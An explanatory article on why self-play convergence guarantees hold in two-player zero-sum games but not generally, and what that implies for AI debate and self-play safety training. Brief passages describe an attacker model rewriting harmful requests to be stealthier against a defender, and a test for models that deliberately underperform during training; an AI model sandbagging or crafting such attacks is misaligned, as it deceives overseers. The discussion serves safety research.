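# Why self-play convergence guarantees fail outside two-player zero-sum games, and what that means for AI debate

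## What is self-play, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Self-play is a way of training a computer program to play a game by having it play against copies of itself. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The agent doesn't need human opponents because it plays against its own current or earlier versions, so its opponents improve as it does. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the settings where self-play has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

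Since 2018, AI safety researchers have proposed using the same kind of training to make language models honest or hard to misuse. The game-theoretic case for these proposals assumes that training will settle into an equilibrium and that behaviour at the equilibrium is good. Whether training settles depends on the game and on what "settling" means.

### Games, strategies and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of some players, a set of strategies open to each, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for each combination of strategies. If there are two players and only a few strategies, a table called the payoff matrix holds the whole game. Here is the matrix for rock-paper-scissors, with the row player's payoffs:

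| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The column player receives the same numbers with the signs reversed, so the two players' payoffs always add up to zero and the game is zero-sum. If a tournament instead awards one point for a win, half a point for a draw and nothing for a loss, the two scores always add up to one and the game is constant-sum. Subtracting half a point from every score makes the game zero-sum again without changing how the strategies rank against each other.

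In a general-sum game, the payoffs don't have to add up to a fixed number. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) uses a version in which two suspects each decide whether to stay silent or accuse the other. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both accuse, each serves three. If only one accuses, the accuser goes free and the other serves five. The total is two, five or six years depending on their choices, so the players can gain or lose together.

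"Always play rock" is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to the pure ones, such as rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. In larger games, a strategy is a rule for how to act in every situation the player might meet. Machine learning researchers usually call this a policy, and a language model's policy is the probability of each possible reply to each possible prompt.

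A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the opponent. Suppose the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. Then, on average:

- rock earns s − p,
- paper earns r − s,
- scissors earns p − r.

Against the half-quarter-quarter mixture above, paper earns 1/4, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 1/4. The best response is to play paper every time, even though the opponent only leans towards rock. The three expressions add up to zero, so at least one is positive unless all are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are each one third. Every strategy except the uniform mixture therefore loses, on average, to some other strategy.

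A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability 1/3. If one player used any other strategy, the other could find a strategy that wins on average. The losing player could then break even on average by switching to equal probabilities, so at least one player could always gain by changing strategy.

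In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy protects a player against the worst case but may not exploit a weak opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses each move with equal probability breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock and would be easy to beat. This protection makes equilibrium an attractive training target in two-player zero-sum games, but it does not carry over to games in general. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both suspects to accuse each other, and each then serves two more years than if both had stayed silent.

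### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

Exploitability measures how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response while the other players keep their strategies fixed. The sum is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

If two players both always play rock, they draw every game and each earns 0. Either could earn 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1 + 1 = 2. If both use the uniform mixture, neither can gain by switching, and the exploitability is 0. If one always plays rock and the other mixes uniformly, each still earns 0 on average, but the second player could earn 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. All three pairs average 0, but only in the second are both players safe from a better opponent.

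Published figures for identical play can differ by a factor of two because conventions differ. Murphy calls the sum "NashConv" and uses "exploitability" for half of it in two-player games, which would give always-rock a score of 1. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the sum by the number of players, which also gives half for two players. The figures here are sums.

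Measuring exploitability requires a best response, which nobody can compute exactly in a large game. The usual substitute, which Murphy also mentions, is to freeze the agent and train a new opponent against it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The opponent's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If they are small, the agent may be robust, or the opponent may have been trained badly.

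### The self-play loop

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the simplest form of self-play as a short algorithm. In words:

1. Start with some agent, for example one that plays at random.
2. Freeze a copy of the agent to serve as the opponent.
3. Train the agent until it does better against that copy, using any learning method that works.
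4. Freeze a copy of the improved agent as the new opponent and go back to step 3.
5. When the training budget runs out, keep the latest version.

Many real systems skip the freezing and update both sides continuously. Murphy explains that in a symmetric game such as chess, one network can play both sides if the program swaps the two players' pieces in the input. Each side then treats the other as part of its environment, and standard single-agent methods apply. When the roles differ, one model can still play both if it receives separate instructions for each. Zhang and colleagues describe a more general loop that keeps a pool of past agents and a rule for drawing opponents from it. The simple version is the special case where the rule always picks the newest agent.

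The usual convergence proofs for reinforcement learning assume an environment that follows fixed rules. That assumption fails when we treat a learning opponent as part of the environment, because the opponent may soon correct a weakness the agent has just learned to exploit.

Self-play can cycle in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the first agent always plays rock, and step 3 finds a full best response each time. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor in every game, yet the fourth is identical to the first. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the loop makes overall progress only if beating the latest version also means beating all the earlier ones, and that assumption fails here.

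### Three things called convergence

Researchers say that self-play "converges" in at least three senses, and this small example pulls them apart.

The strongest sense is last-iterate convergence, in which the agent's current strategy approaches equilibrium as training continues. This sense matters most in practice because developers normally release the final version. It never happens in the example, because the agent always holds a pure strategy, and a pair of such agents has the same exploitability of 2 after the millionth round as after the first.

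A weaker sense of convergence concerns the average strategy, which is the mixture of all the strategies the agent has used during training. After three rounds of the loop, that mixture is one third rock, one third paper and one third scissors, which is the equilibrium, and the mixture stays close to the equilibrium from then on. To play the average strategy, a developer would have to keep the old versions and draw one at random before each game, or train another network to imitate the mixture. Averaging the networks' weights would not generally produce it.

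The loop's average matches the equilibrium in ordinary rock-paper-scissors partly by luck. Suppose a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1, and the loser loses 2. At the new equilibrium, each player chooses paper half the time, rock a quarter of the time and scissors a quarter of the time. The loop still runs from rock to paper to scissors and back, so its average is still one third of each. Against that average, always playing rock gains an average of 1/3 of a point per game, and the exploitability of two players who both use the average is 2/3. The proofs that averages approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games therefore concern more careful learning rules than "beat the latest version".

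In the third and loosest sense, self-play converges when the win rate stops changing. This is the easiest sense to observe but the least informative. An agent playing a current copy of itself scores exactly 50% in any symmetric game, counting a draw as half a win, however well or badly it plays. Testing it against its predecessors does not help much. The rock player in the loop beats the third of them that played scissors, draws with the third that played rock and loses to the third that played paper, which again makes 50%. After a few hundred rounds, every version scores within a fraction of a percentage point of that figure. A chart of either win rate would be nearly flat even though the strategy changed completely at every step, and it would look the same if the two agents had reached the uniform mixture.

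When the two sides have different roles, their win rates need not be 50%. An attacker might succeed in a steady 20% of attempts. That could mean that neither side can improve, that both are improving at the same pace, or that both are cycling through the same strategies. Telling these apart requires estimating exploitability, or at least running matches against opponents from outside the current pairing.

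### Debate and red-teaming as games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate as a training method for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A judge, who is human in the original proposal, reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent's reward is its probability of winning. The two probabilities add up to one, so the game as specified is constant-sum.

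Automated red-teaming trains or prompts one model to find inputs that make another misbehave, so that developers can correct the failures. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets this up as a game in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker receives a seed request and rewrites it, making a harmful request stealthier or a harmless one look suspicious. The defender then replies. In the basic form of the game, a separate reward model scores the exchange between −1 and 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. In the training runs, the attacker earns points for drawing out a harmful reply and also for getting the defender to refuse a harmless request, so the defender cannot win by refusing everything.

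Neither set of rules makes a model honest or safe by itself. Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday, in which the judge can only compare two destinations. Alice names one, and Bob may name another. If Bob always finds a better destination when one exists, Alice can win only by naming the best. If Bob has not learned to look for one, Alice can win with a worse suggestion, and training rewards her for it. Her good answer therefore depends on Bob playing close to a best response. This dependence matters more because Irving and colleagues intend debate mainly for training. When the system is in use, it can stop after stating its answer, without an opponent to object.

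The safety claims describe play at equilibrium. Irving and colleagues hope that in every Nash equilibrium of debate, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They separately hope that self-play can find an approximate equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every possible prompt safely, as measured by the reward model, but they acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

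The safety case in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly depends on training converging. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The first key claim in this one is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. The second, which applies only if the first is true, is that a system playing such an equilibrium makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases.

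Buhl and colleagues suggest treating diminishing returns from further training and roughly reasonable outputs as evidence that training has converged. This is close to the third and loosest sense of convergence, and they count it only towards a local equilibrium. Showing that the equilibrium is global also requires evidence that the models have not left better strategies unexplored, and they say nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of that. They also propose holding one debater fixed, training the other further, and checking whether the fixed debater's reward falls. They intend this as a test for models that deliberately hold back during training, but it also estimates one debater's share of the pair's exploitability.

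## What does self-play guarantee in a two-player zero-sum game?

The guarantees start from the minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let u(x, y) be the row player's expected payoff when the row player uses the mixed strategy x and the column player uses y. The column player's payoff is −u(x, y). Two numbers describe how these strategies do in the worst case:

- floor(x) is the least the row player can get with x, whatever the column player does;
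- ceiling(y) is the most the row player can get against y.

No floor is higher than any ceiling, because u(x, y) always lies between floor(x) and ceiling(y). By the minimax theorem, the highest floor equals the lowest ceiling in any game with finitely many pure strategies. Textbooks write this as max min u = min max u and call the common number the value of the game, v.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, explain the theorem in terms of who moves first. The highest floor is what the row player gets after announcing a mixed strategy and letting the column player respond. The lowest ceiling is what the row player gets when the column player announces first. The two are equal, so announcing first is not a disadvantage when players can use mixed strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who announces "rock" will lose to paper, but one who announces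 the uniform mixture still breaks even on average.

### One value and interchangeable equilibria

Starting from a pair (x, y), the row player could gain ceiling(y) − u(x, y) by switching to a best response, and the column player could gain u(x, y) − floor(x). Adding the two gives

exploitability of (x, y) = ceiling(y) − floor(x).

Exploitability is zero only when the floor and the ceiling both equal v. An equilibrium strategy therefore secures the value of the game against every opponent, and every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs. In an approximate equilibrium with exploitability 0.01, each player's strategy falls at most 0.01 short of the value against any opponent, because v lies between the floor and the ceiling.

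The condition for equilibrium also splits into one requirement on x alone and one on y alone, so if (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, (x, y′) is too. This property is called interchangeability. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes a variant of rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move, water, which draws against everything. Both players choosing water is an equilibrium, and so is both players mixing evenly over the original three moves. If one player has learned to play water and the other has learned the even mix, they are still in equilibrium.

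In a two-player constant-sum game, self-play that reaches a Nash equilibrium produces strategies that secure the game's value against any later opponent (MacQueen and Wright, 2023, *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*). This guarantee matters because an agent rarely faces its training partner after training.

For a small game, linear programming can compute an equilibrium from the payoff matrix. The matrix for a game like poker is far too large to write down, so researchers use repeated play instead.

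### Why low regret means low exploitability

Suppose the players use strategies x₁, …, x_T and y₁, …, y_T over T rounds. The row player's regret, R1, is the most that any single fixed strategy x would have earned against the same opponents, minus what the row player did earn:

R1 = max over x of [u(x, y₁) + … + u(x, y_T)] − [u(x₁, y₁) + … + u(x_T, y_T)].

The column player's regret, R2, has the same form with −u in place of u. A player who keeps choosing rock against an opponent who keeps choosing paper adds 2 to their regret each round, because scissors would have earned 1 instead of −1.

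Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies. The following proof, adapted from Schmid, shows that their exploitability is (R1 + R2)/T.

1. Let S be the row player's total payoff over the T rounds. Expected payoffs average in the same way as strategies do, so playing x against y₁, …, y_T earns T × u(x, ȳ) in total. The best fixed x would have earned T × ceiling(ȳ), and R1 = T × ceiling(ȳ) − S.
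2. The column player's total payoff is −S. The best fixed strategy for the column player would have held the row player to T × floor(x̄), so R2 = S − T × floor(x̄).
3. Adding the two lines cancels S and leaves R1 + R2 = T × [ceiling(ȳ) − floor(x̄)]. Dividing by T gives the exploitability of the averages.

The convergence proof adds the two players' regrets and uses the zero-sum assumption to simplify the sum. The row player's total winnings equal the column player's total losses, so these totals cancel and the sum depends only on the players' average strategies. In a general-sum game, the totals need not cancel, and the pair of average strategies can be far from equilibrium even when both players have almost no regret.

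The result turns a problem about two interacting learners into a problem about one. If each player uses a rule whose regret grows more slowly than T, the exploitability of the averages goes to zero.

### Multiplicative weights

One such rule is multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge. The player gives each of its n pure strategies a weight, starting at 1, and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the player calculates the payoff each pure strategy would have earned against the opponent's latest strategy, and multiplies the pure strategy's weight by e^(η × payoff), where η is a small step size. Strategies that would have done well gradually become more likely.

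For payoffs between 0 and 1, the regret is at most (ln n)/η + ηT/8. The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at n. After T rounds it is at least e^(η × B), where B is what the best fixed strategy would have earned, because that strategy's own weight has grown to this size. In each round the total also grows by a factor of at most e^(η × p + η²/8), where p is the player's expected payoff in that round. Comparing the two bounds and taking logarithms gives the result. Koehler (2026), in *Playing games with the exponentially weighted forecaster*, works through the proof and gives the best step size, η = √(8 ln n / T), for which

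regret ≤ √((T ln n)/2).

The bound holds no matter how the opponent chooses its moves, including when the opponent is a copy of the same learner.

In rock-paper-scissors scored as 1 for a win, 1/2 for a draw and 0 for a loss, n = 3 and ln 3 is about 1.10, so over T = 10,000 rounds each player's regret is at most √5,493, or about 74.1. The exploitability of their average strategies is therefore at most 2 × 74.1/10,000, or about 0.015. On a scale from −1 to 1, every payoff difference doubles, so the bound becomes 0.03. This bound covers the worst case among all games with three strategies per player. In rock-paper-scissors itself, two players who start with equal weights are already at equilibrium, so their weights never change.

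Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The number of strategies matters much less because it enters through a logarithm. With a million strategies per player, the bound after 10,000 rounds is only about 0.053. Choosing the step size above requires knowing T in advance. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) shows that a gradually shrinking step size removes this requirement and raises the regret bound only to √(T ln n), so the bound in the example becomes 0.021.

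Freund and Schapire also use a regret bound of this kind to prove the minimax theorem. Repeated play can bring the payoff one player can guarantee arbitrarily close to the limit the other player can impose on it, so the highest such guarantee must equal the lowest such limit.

### Fictitious play

Fictitious play is an older and simpler method that needs no weights or step size. Each player plays a best response to how often the opponent has made each move so far. The only change from the self-play loop described earlier is that the agent responds to the opponent's whole history instead of its latest version. George Brown proposed the method in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) points out that Brown had the players update in turn, while nearly all later work has them update simultaneously.

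The general regret bounds don't cover fictitious play. Its moves are predictable, so an opponent who knows the rule can make its regret grow in proportion to T. But Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the averages converge when both sides follow the rule, with either way of updating.

Robinson's proof uses a running total for each row, which is what that row would have earned so far against the column player's actual moves. It also uses a total for each column, which is what the row player's actual moves would have earned against that column. In each round, the row player picks the row with the highest total, and the column player picks the column with the lowest. The gap between the highest row total and the lowest column total, divided by the number of rounds t, is the exploitability of the players' average strategies. Robinson shows by induction on the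 size of the matrix that for any ε > 0, the gap eventually stays below εt.

1. In a game with one row and one column, the gap is always zero. Assume that the claim holds for every smaller game made by deleting rows or columns. Then there is a block length L such that the gap in any of these smaller games is below εL/2 after L rounds.
2. Cut play in the full game into blocks of L rounds. If some row or column is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without it, and the gap grows by less than εL/2. (Robinson allows the tallies to start from unequal values, so the smaller game can begin in the middle of play.)
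3. If every row and column is a best response at some point in the block, no tally can have fallen far behind. With payoffs between −a and a, a tally moves by at most a per round, so the row tallies end the block within 2aL of each other, and so do the column tallies. Both sets come from the same payoff matrix, which means that the lowest row tally can't exceed the highest column tally. The gap is therefore at most 4aL, however large it was before the block.
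4. After t rounds the gap is at most 4aL + εt/2, which is no more than εt once t reaches 8aL/ε.

### How fast is fictitious play?

For a game with m rows and n columns, the induction implies only that exploitability falls at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), up to a constant. With ten strategies per player, this bound is t^(−1/18), so halving the exploitability could take 2¹⁸ (262,144) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is t^(−1/2) in every game, the same as for multiplicative weights.

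Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, refuted the strong form of the conjecture, which allows ties between best responses to be broken in any way. In their game, each player picks one of n numbers, and the row player wins 1 if the numbers match. Ties are common, and breaking them in the least helpful way slowed convergence to t^(−1/n). This left open whether the conjecture holds when players break ties by a fixed rule, and a later proof showed that it does for this game.

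Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, showed that convergence can be slow however ties are broken. The paper gives a game with ten strategies per player in which the rate is t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first move. The game links three copies of rock-paper-scissors so that play in one copy undoes progress in the others. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended the idea. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 strategies per player, a rate of exactly t^(−1/k), and no ties after the first move. At k = 10, which takes 116 strategies, halving the exploitability requires about 1,024 times as many rounds. They checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

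Fictitious play always converges in these games, but no single power of t bounds its convergence rate in all of them. Abernethy and colleagues leave open whether fictitious play can be as slow as t^(−1/n) in games with n strategies without relying on ties. They also leave open which games meet Karlin's rate.

### Poker

The largest practical success of this theory is in two-player poker. A pure strategy in poker specifies an action for every combination of cards and bets a player might see, so the number of pure strategies is exponential in the size of the game. The multiplicative weights bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, but the algorithm has to store a weight for every strategy, which is infeasible for a game this large.

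Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, avoids having to list every strategy. It runs a separate learner at each decision point. A decision point is defined by what the player knows, which in poker is their own cards and the betting so far. As Schmid describes it, the algorithm computes how much better each action would have done than the player's current mixture, and weights the difference by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead to that point if the player were trying to reach it. An action's regret is the sum of these weighted differences over all rounds so far. The learner then chooses actions in proportion to their regret, ignoring any action whose total is negative. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret in the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points,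 so keeping each of those low keeps total regret low. When both players do this, the averaging theorem implies that their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

CFR+, a variant that the hobbyist Oskari Tammelin published in 2014, resets negative regret totals to zero, updates the players in turn and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Updating in turn needs its own justification, because the theorem assumes that both players' regrets refer to the same sequence of strategy pairs. Without that assumption, some low-regret rules can fail to converge, but the one in CFR still converges. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues used CFR+ to solve, to a close approximation, two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes. Schmid wrote in 2021 that it was the largest game with hidden information played by people that anyone had solved. CFR+ often converges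 much faster than its proven bound, and according to Schmid nobody really knows why.

### The average and the final model

The theorem limits the exploitability of the average strategies x̄ and ȳ, but not of the players' final strategies x_T and y_T, which may still be circling the equilibrium.

Fictitious play in ordinary rock-paper-scissors shows how much the average and current strategies can differ. Wang gives the sequence when both players start with rock and break ties the same way: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on through the odd numbers. After 9,801 rounds, each player has chosen rock 3,201 times, paper 3,267 times and scissors 3,333 times. With payoffs from −1 to 1, the exploitability of these averages is about 0.013. Yet both players have chosen scissors in each of the last 197 rounds. If a developer stopped there and kept the current strategy, the agent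 would always play scissors, and two such agents have an exploitability of 2.

A poker solver can return the average strategy because it keeps a table with a running sum for every decision point. Each strategy's contribution to that sum must be weighted by how often the strategy reaches the decision point. Schmid explains why with an example in which a player reaches a position only by choosing "left" twice. One strategy chooses left 80% of the time and another 20%, so they reach the position with probability 0.64 and 0.04, and an even mixture of the two reaches it with probability 0.34. Averaging the probabilities move by move gives a 50% chance of left each time, which reaches the position with probability only 0.25.

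Neural-network training usually has no such table. It overwrites the parameters at each step and keeps the final model, which the averaging theorem does not cover.

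## Why do the players' strategies keep circling, and what makes them settle?

The rock-paper-scissors loop occurs because each version jumps to a full best response. But even in a two-player zero-sum game with a single equilibrium, players who adjust their strategies gradually can still circle it forever or spiral away from it.

### Circling in a very small game

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The second player wins 1 from the first if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the second player's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). Let x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1, so the payoff is xy. The first player chooses x to make xy small, and the second chooses y to make it large. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both show heads half the time. The exploitability is |x| + |y|, so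 it grows with the distance from equilibrium.

Suppose both players repeatedly take a small step in the direction that improves their own payoff fastest. With step size η, and both moving at once, the update is

new x = x − ηy,
new y = y + ηx.

When we square both lines and add them, the terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01, or about 1.005, at each step. After 100 steps it has grown by a factor of about 1.64. Meanwhile the pair (x, y) goes round the equilibrium about once every 63 steps. A smaller step slows the spiral but can't reverse it, because 1 + η² is always above 1. (The formula applies until a probability reaches 0 or 1.)

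The strategies keep circling because each player's best direction depends only on the opponent's current strategy. If the second player leans towards heads, the first moves towards tails. The second then follows towards tails, and the first turns back towards heads.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses this game to show how the extragradient method corrects the problem. The players look ahead before they move:

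1. They calculate a trial step as before, to x − ηy and y + ηx.
2. They return to the starting point and take the real step in the direction that would be best at the trial point. The new x is x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy, and the new y is y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

The cross terms cancel again, and each step now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴. For η = 0.1 this is 0.9901, so the distance shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in 100 steps. In this game the method converges for any step size below 1.

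### Cycling in larger games

If the steps in the xy game become infinitely small, x² + y² stays constant and the players circle the origin at a fixed distance. In *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved a general version of this for "follow the regularised leader", a family of rules that includes multiplicative weights. Under these rules, a player maximises the total payoff so far minus a penalty that usually favours spreading probability over many pure strategies. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players give every pure strategy some probability, then in continuous time almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

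The proof uses the differences between the total payoffs of a player's pure strategies, since these determine the player's mixed strategy. A quantity analogous to x² + y² stays constant, which keeps the differences bounded. The motion also preserves volume, so a cloud of starting points cannot shrink onto the equilibrium. A theorem Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 implies that bounded, volume-preserving motion keeps returning to where it began.

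If no equilibrium uses every pure strategy, the strategies that appear in no equilibrium die out and the players cycle among the rest. Play settles only when the game has a single equilibrium and that equilibrium is pure. Each player's total regret stays below a fixed constant however long play continues, which is better than the √T bound for multiplicative weights in separate rounds. Low regret therefore doesn't imply that the current strategies settle.

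With separate rounds, the players' strategies drift outwards, as they do in the xy game. In *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved that multiplicative weights moves away from equilibria that use every pure strategy and towards the boundary, where some strategies have almost no probability. They measured the distance from equilibrium by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The drift can happen even when the step size decreases over time. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) extends the result to a version with random sampling.

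In Garrido-Merchán's simulation of rock-paper-scissors, one player starts with probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the other starts with 0.35, 0.4 and 0.25, and both use multiplicative weights with step size 0.1. After 2,000 rounds, their combined KL divergence from the uniform mixture has risen from 0.036 to 1.202. The average strategies still converge, but the latest ones become easier to exploit.

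### Best responses when nothing is hidden

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, neither player sees the other's move before choosing. In games of perfect information, such as chess, players see every earlier move, but Schmid shows that repeatedly best-responding to the latest opponent can fail there too. In a game that works much like his counterexample, an attacker goes left or right, and a defender who sees the choice either blocks that side or leaves it open. The defender wins by blocking.

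1. The attacker starts by going left. Blocking on the left is a best response, and the defender's plan for the right makes no difference to the result. The defender may therefore leave the right open.
2. The attacker's best response is to go right, and it wins.
3. The defender now blocks on the right. The plan for the left no longer matters, so the defender may leave that side open.
4. The attacker goes left again, and the cycle repeats.

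Every version of the defender loses to one of the attacker's two moves. Averaging the versions doesn't fix this, because an even mixture of the two defenders blocks each move only half the time, while a defender who always blocks would never lose.

If both players stop changing their strategies, they have reached an equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to the opponent's previous one. Once neither changes, the opponent's previous strategy is also its current one, so the two strategies are best responses to each other. This argument requires true best responses, so a training run that stops because its learning method can't find an improvement may not have reached an equilibrium.

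Schmid notes that the procedure does reach optimal play in perfect-information games if each best response also plays well in positions the current opponent never reaches. In the example, the defender would have to block on both sides. This condition isn't enough when players have hidden information, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Optimistic updates

Extragradient needs two gradient calculations per step. Optimistic methods avoid the extra one by predicting the next gradient from the last two. If g is the current gradient and g′ the previous one, the player moves along 2g − g′, which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. In the xy game with η = 0.1, the distance from equilibrium also falls to about 0.61 after 100 steps.

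The optimistic version of gradient steps has a strong last-iterate guarantee in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff matrix. After each step, the method moves the result back to the nearest valid set of probabilities. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work had shown that the exploitability of the players' current strategies falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The constant in this bound depends only on the number of strategies and the size of the payoffs.

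Optimistic multiplicative weights also converges eventually, and its regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. But Cai and colleagues proved that it has no similar last-iterate rate. For any sufficiently small δ, they give a game with two strategies per player in which exploitability is still above a fixed constant after 1/δ rounds. So the size of the game and the number of rounds are not enough to bound how exploitable the current strategies are.

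In Cai and colleagues' game, one player uses the second strategy at equilibrium with a probability of only about δ. Early in training, the first strategy does better for a long time and builds up a large lead in total payoff. When the opponent's play changes, that lead takes many rounds to disappear. Until it does, the player keeps choosing the first strategy, and the pair overshoots the equilibrium. In a simulation with δ = 0.01, the second strategy's probability fell below e⁻⁵⁰, and the researchers needed 1,000 digits of precision to track it.

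Optimistic gradient steps avoid this because a probability can't go above 1. Once the first strategy has all the probability, further success adds nothing that the player must later undo. Cai and colleagues connect this to poker solvers, where resets make CFR+ resemble gradient steps, while the original CFR keeps the whole history. This difference may partly explain why CFR+ is so much faster in practice.

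### Pulling towards a reference strategy

Another remedy changes the payoffs themselves. Each player pays a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy, and a number α sets the strength of the penalty. In the xy game, with the reference at zero and a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance from it, the updates become

new x = x − η(y + αx),
new y = y + η(x − αy).

The squared distance from equilibrium is now multiplied by (1 − ηα)² + η². With η = α = 0.1, this is 0.9901, the same as for extragradient. The factor is below 1 only if η is less than 2α/(1 + α²), or roughly twice α, so a weaker penalty requires smaller steps.

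A designer doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, so the reference usually won't be there, and the players will settle at a compromise. In this game, the compromise is α/√(1 + α²) times as far from equilibrium as the reference is, or about a tenth as far when α = 0.1. The designer can remove the remaining error by gradually reducing both α and the step size, or by moving the reference to the point where the players settled and starting again. With α = 0.1, each restart divides the distance from equilibrium by about ten.

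DeepNash, DeepMind's 2022 program for the board game Stratego, moves the reference in this way, using a method called regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD). As *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) explains, R-NaD subtracts each player's penalty from that player's reward and adds the opponent's penalty, so the modified game is still zero-sum. The current strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium if the reference slowly follows that strategy or the penalty gradually shrinks.

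Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines the reference penalty with a limit on how far one update can go. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give its update rule. At each decision point, the new strategy π maximises

expected payoff − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current strategy),

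where ρ is the reference strategy, which they call the magnet. Solving this for the probability of an action a gives

new π(a) ∝ [current π(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(η × payoff of a)]^(1/(1+αη)).

Setting α to zero gives ordinary multiplicative weights. When α is positive, the outer exponent is below 1, so old payoffs count for less each round. With α = η = 0.1, a payoff from 100 rounds ago counts for about 37% as much as a new one. The penalty thus prevents the build-up of old payoffs that slows optimistic multiplicative weights.

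If α stays fixed and the reference is uniform, the method converges to a quantal-response equilibrium, according to *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026). At such an equilibrium, players choose better moves more often but still sometimes choose worse ones. Reaching a Nash equilibrium requires reducing α or moving the reference.

### What carries over to neural networks

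These guarantees assume that a player can adjust the probabilities in a strategy directly, and that expected payoff is linear in those probabilities. Training a neural network adjusts its weights instead. Changing one weight alters the moves in many positions at once, and the payoff is not linear in the weights. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) shows that, for a large class of games without that structure, gradient training can cycle or settle at points that aren't solutions of the game.

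The proofs for regularised methods also don't cover the way DeepNash and similar systems represent strategies. According to *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, the proofs apply when a strategy assigns probabilities to complete plans or to whole sequences of a player's own moves. These systems instead output probabilities for the next move at each decision point.

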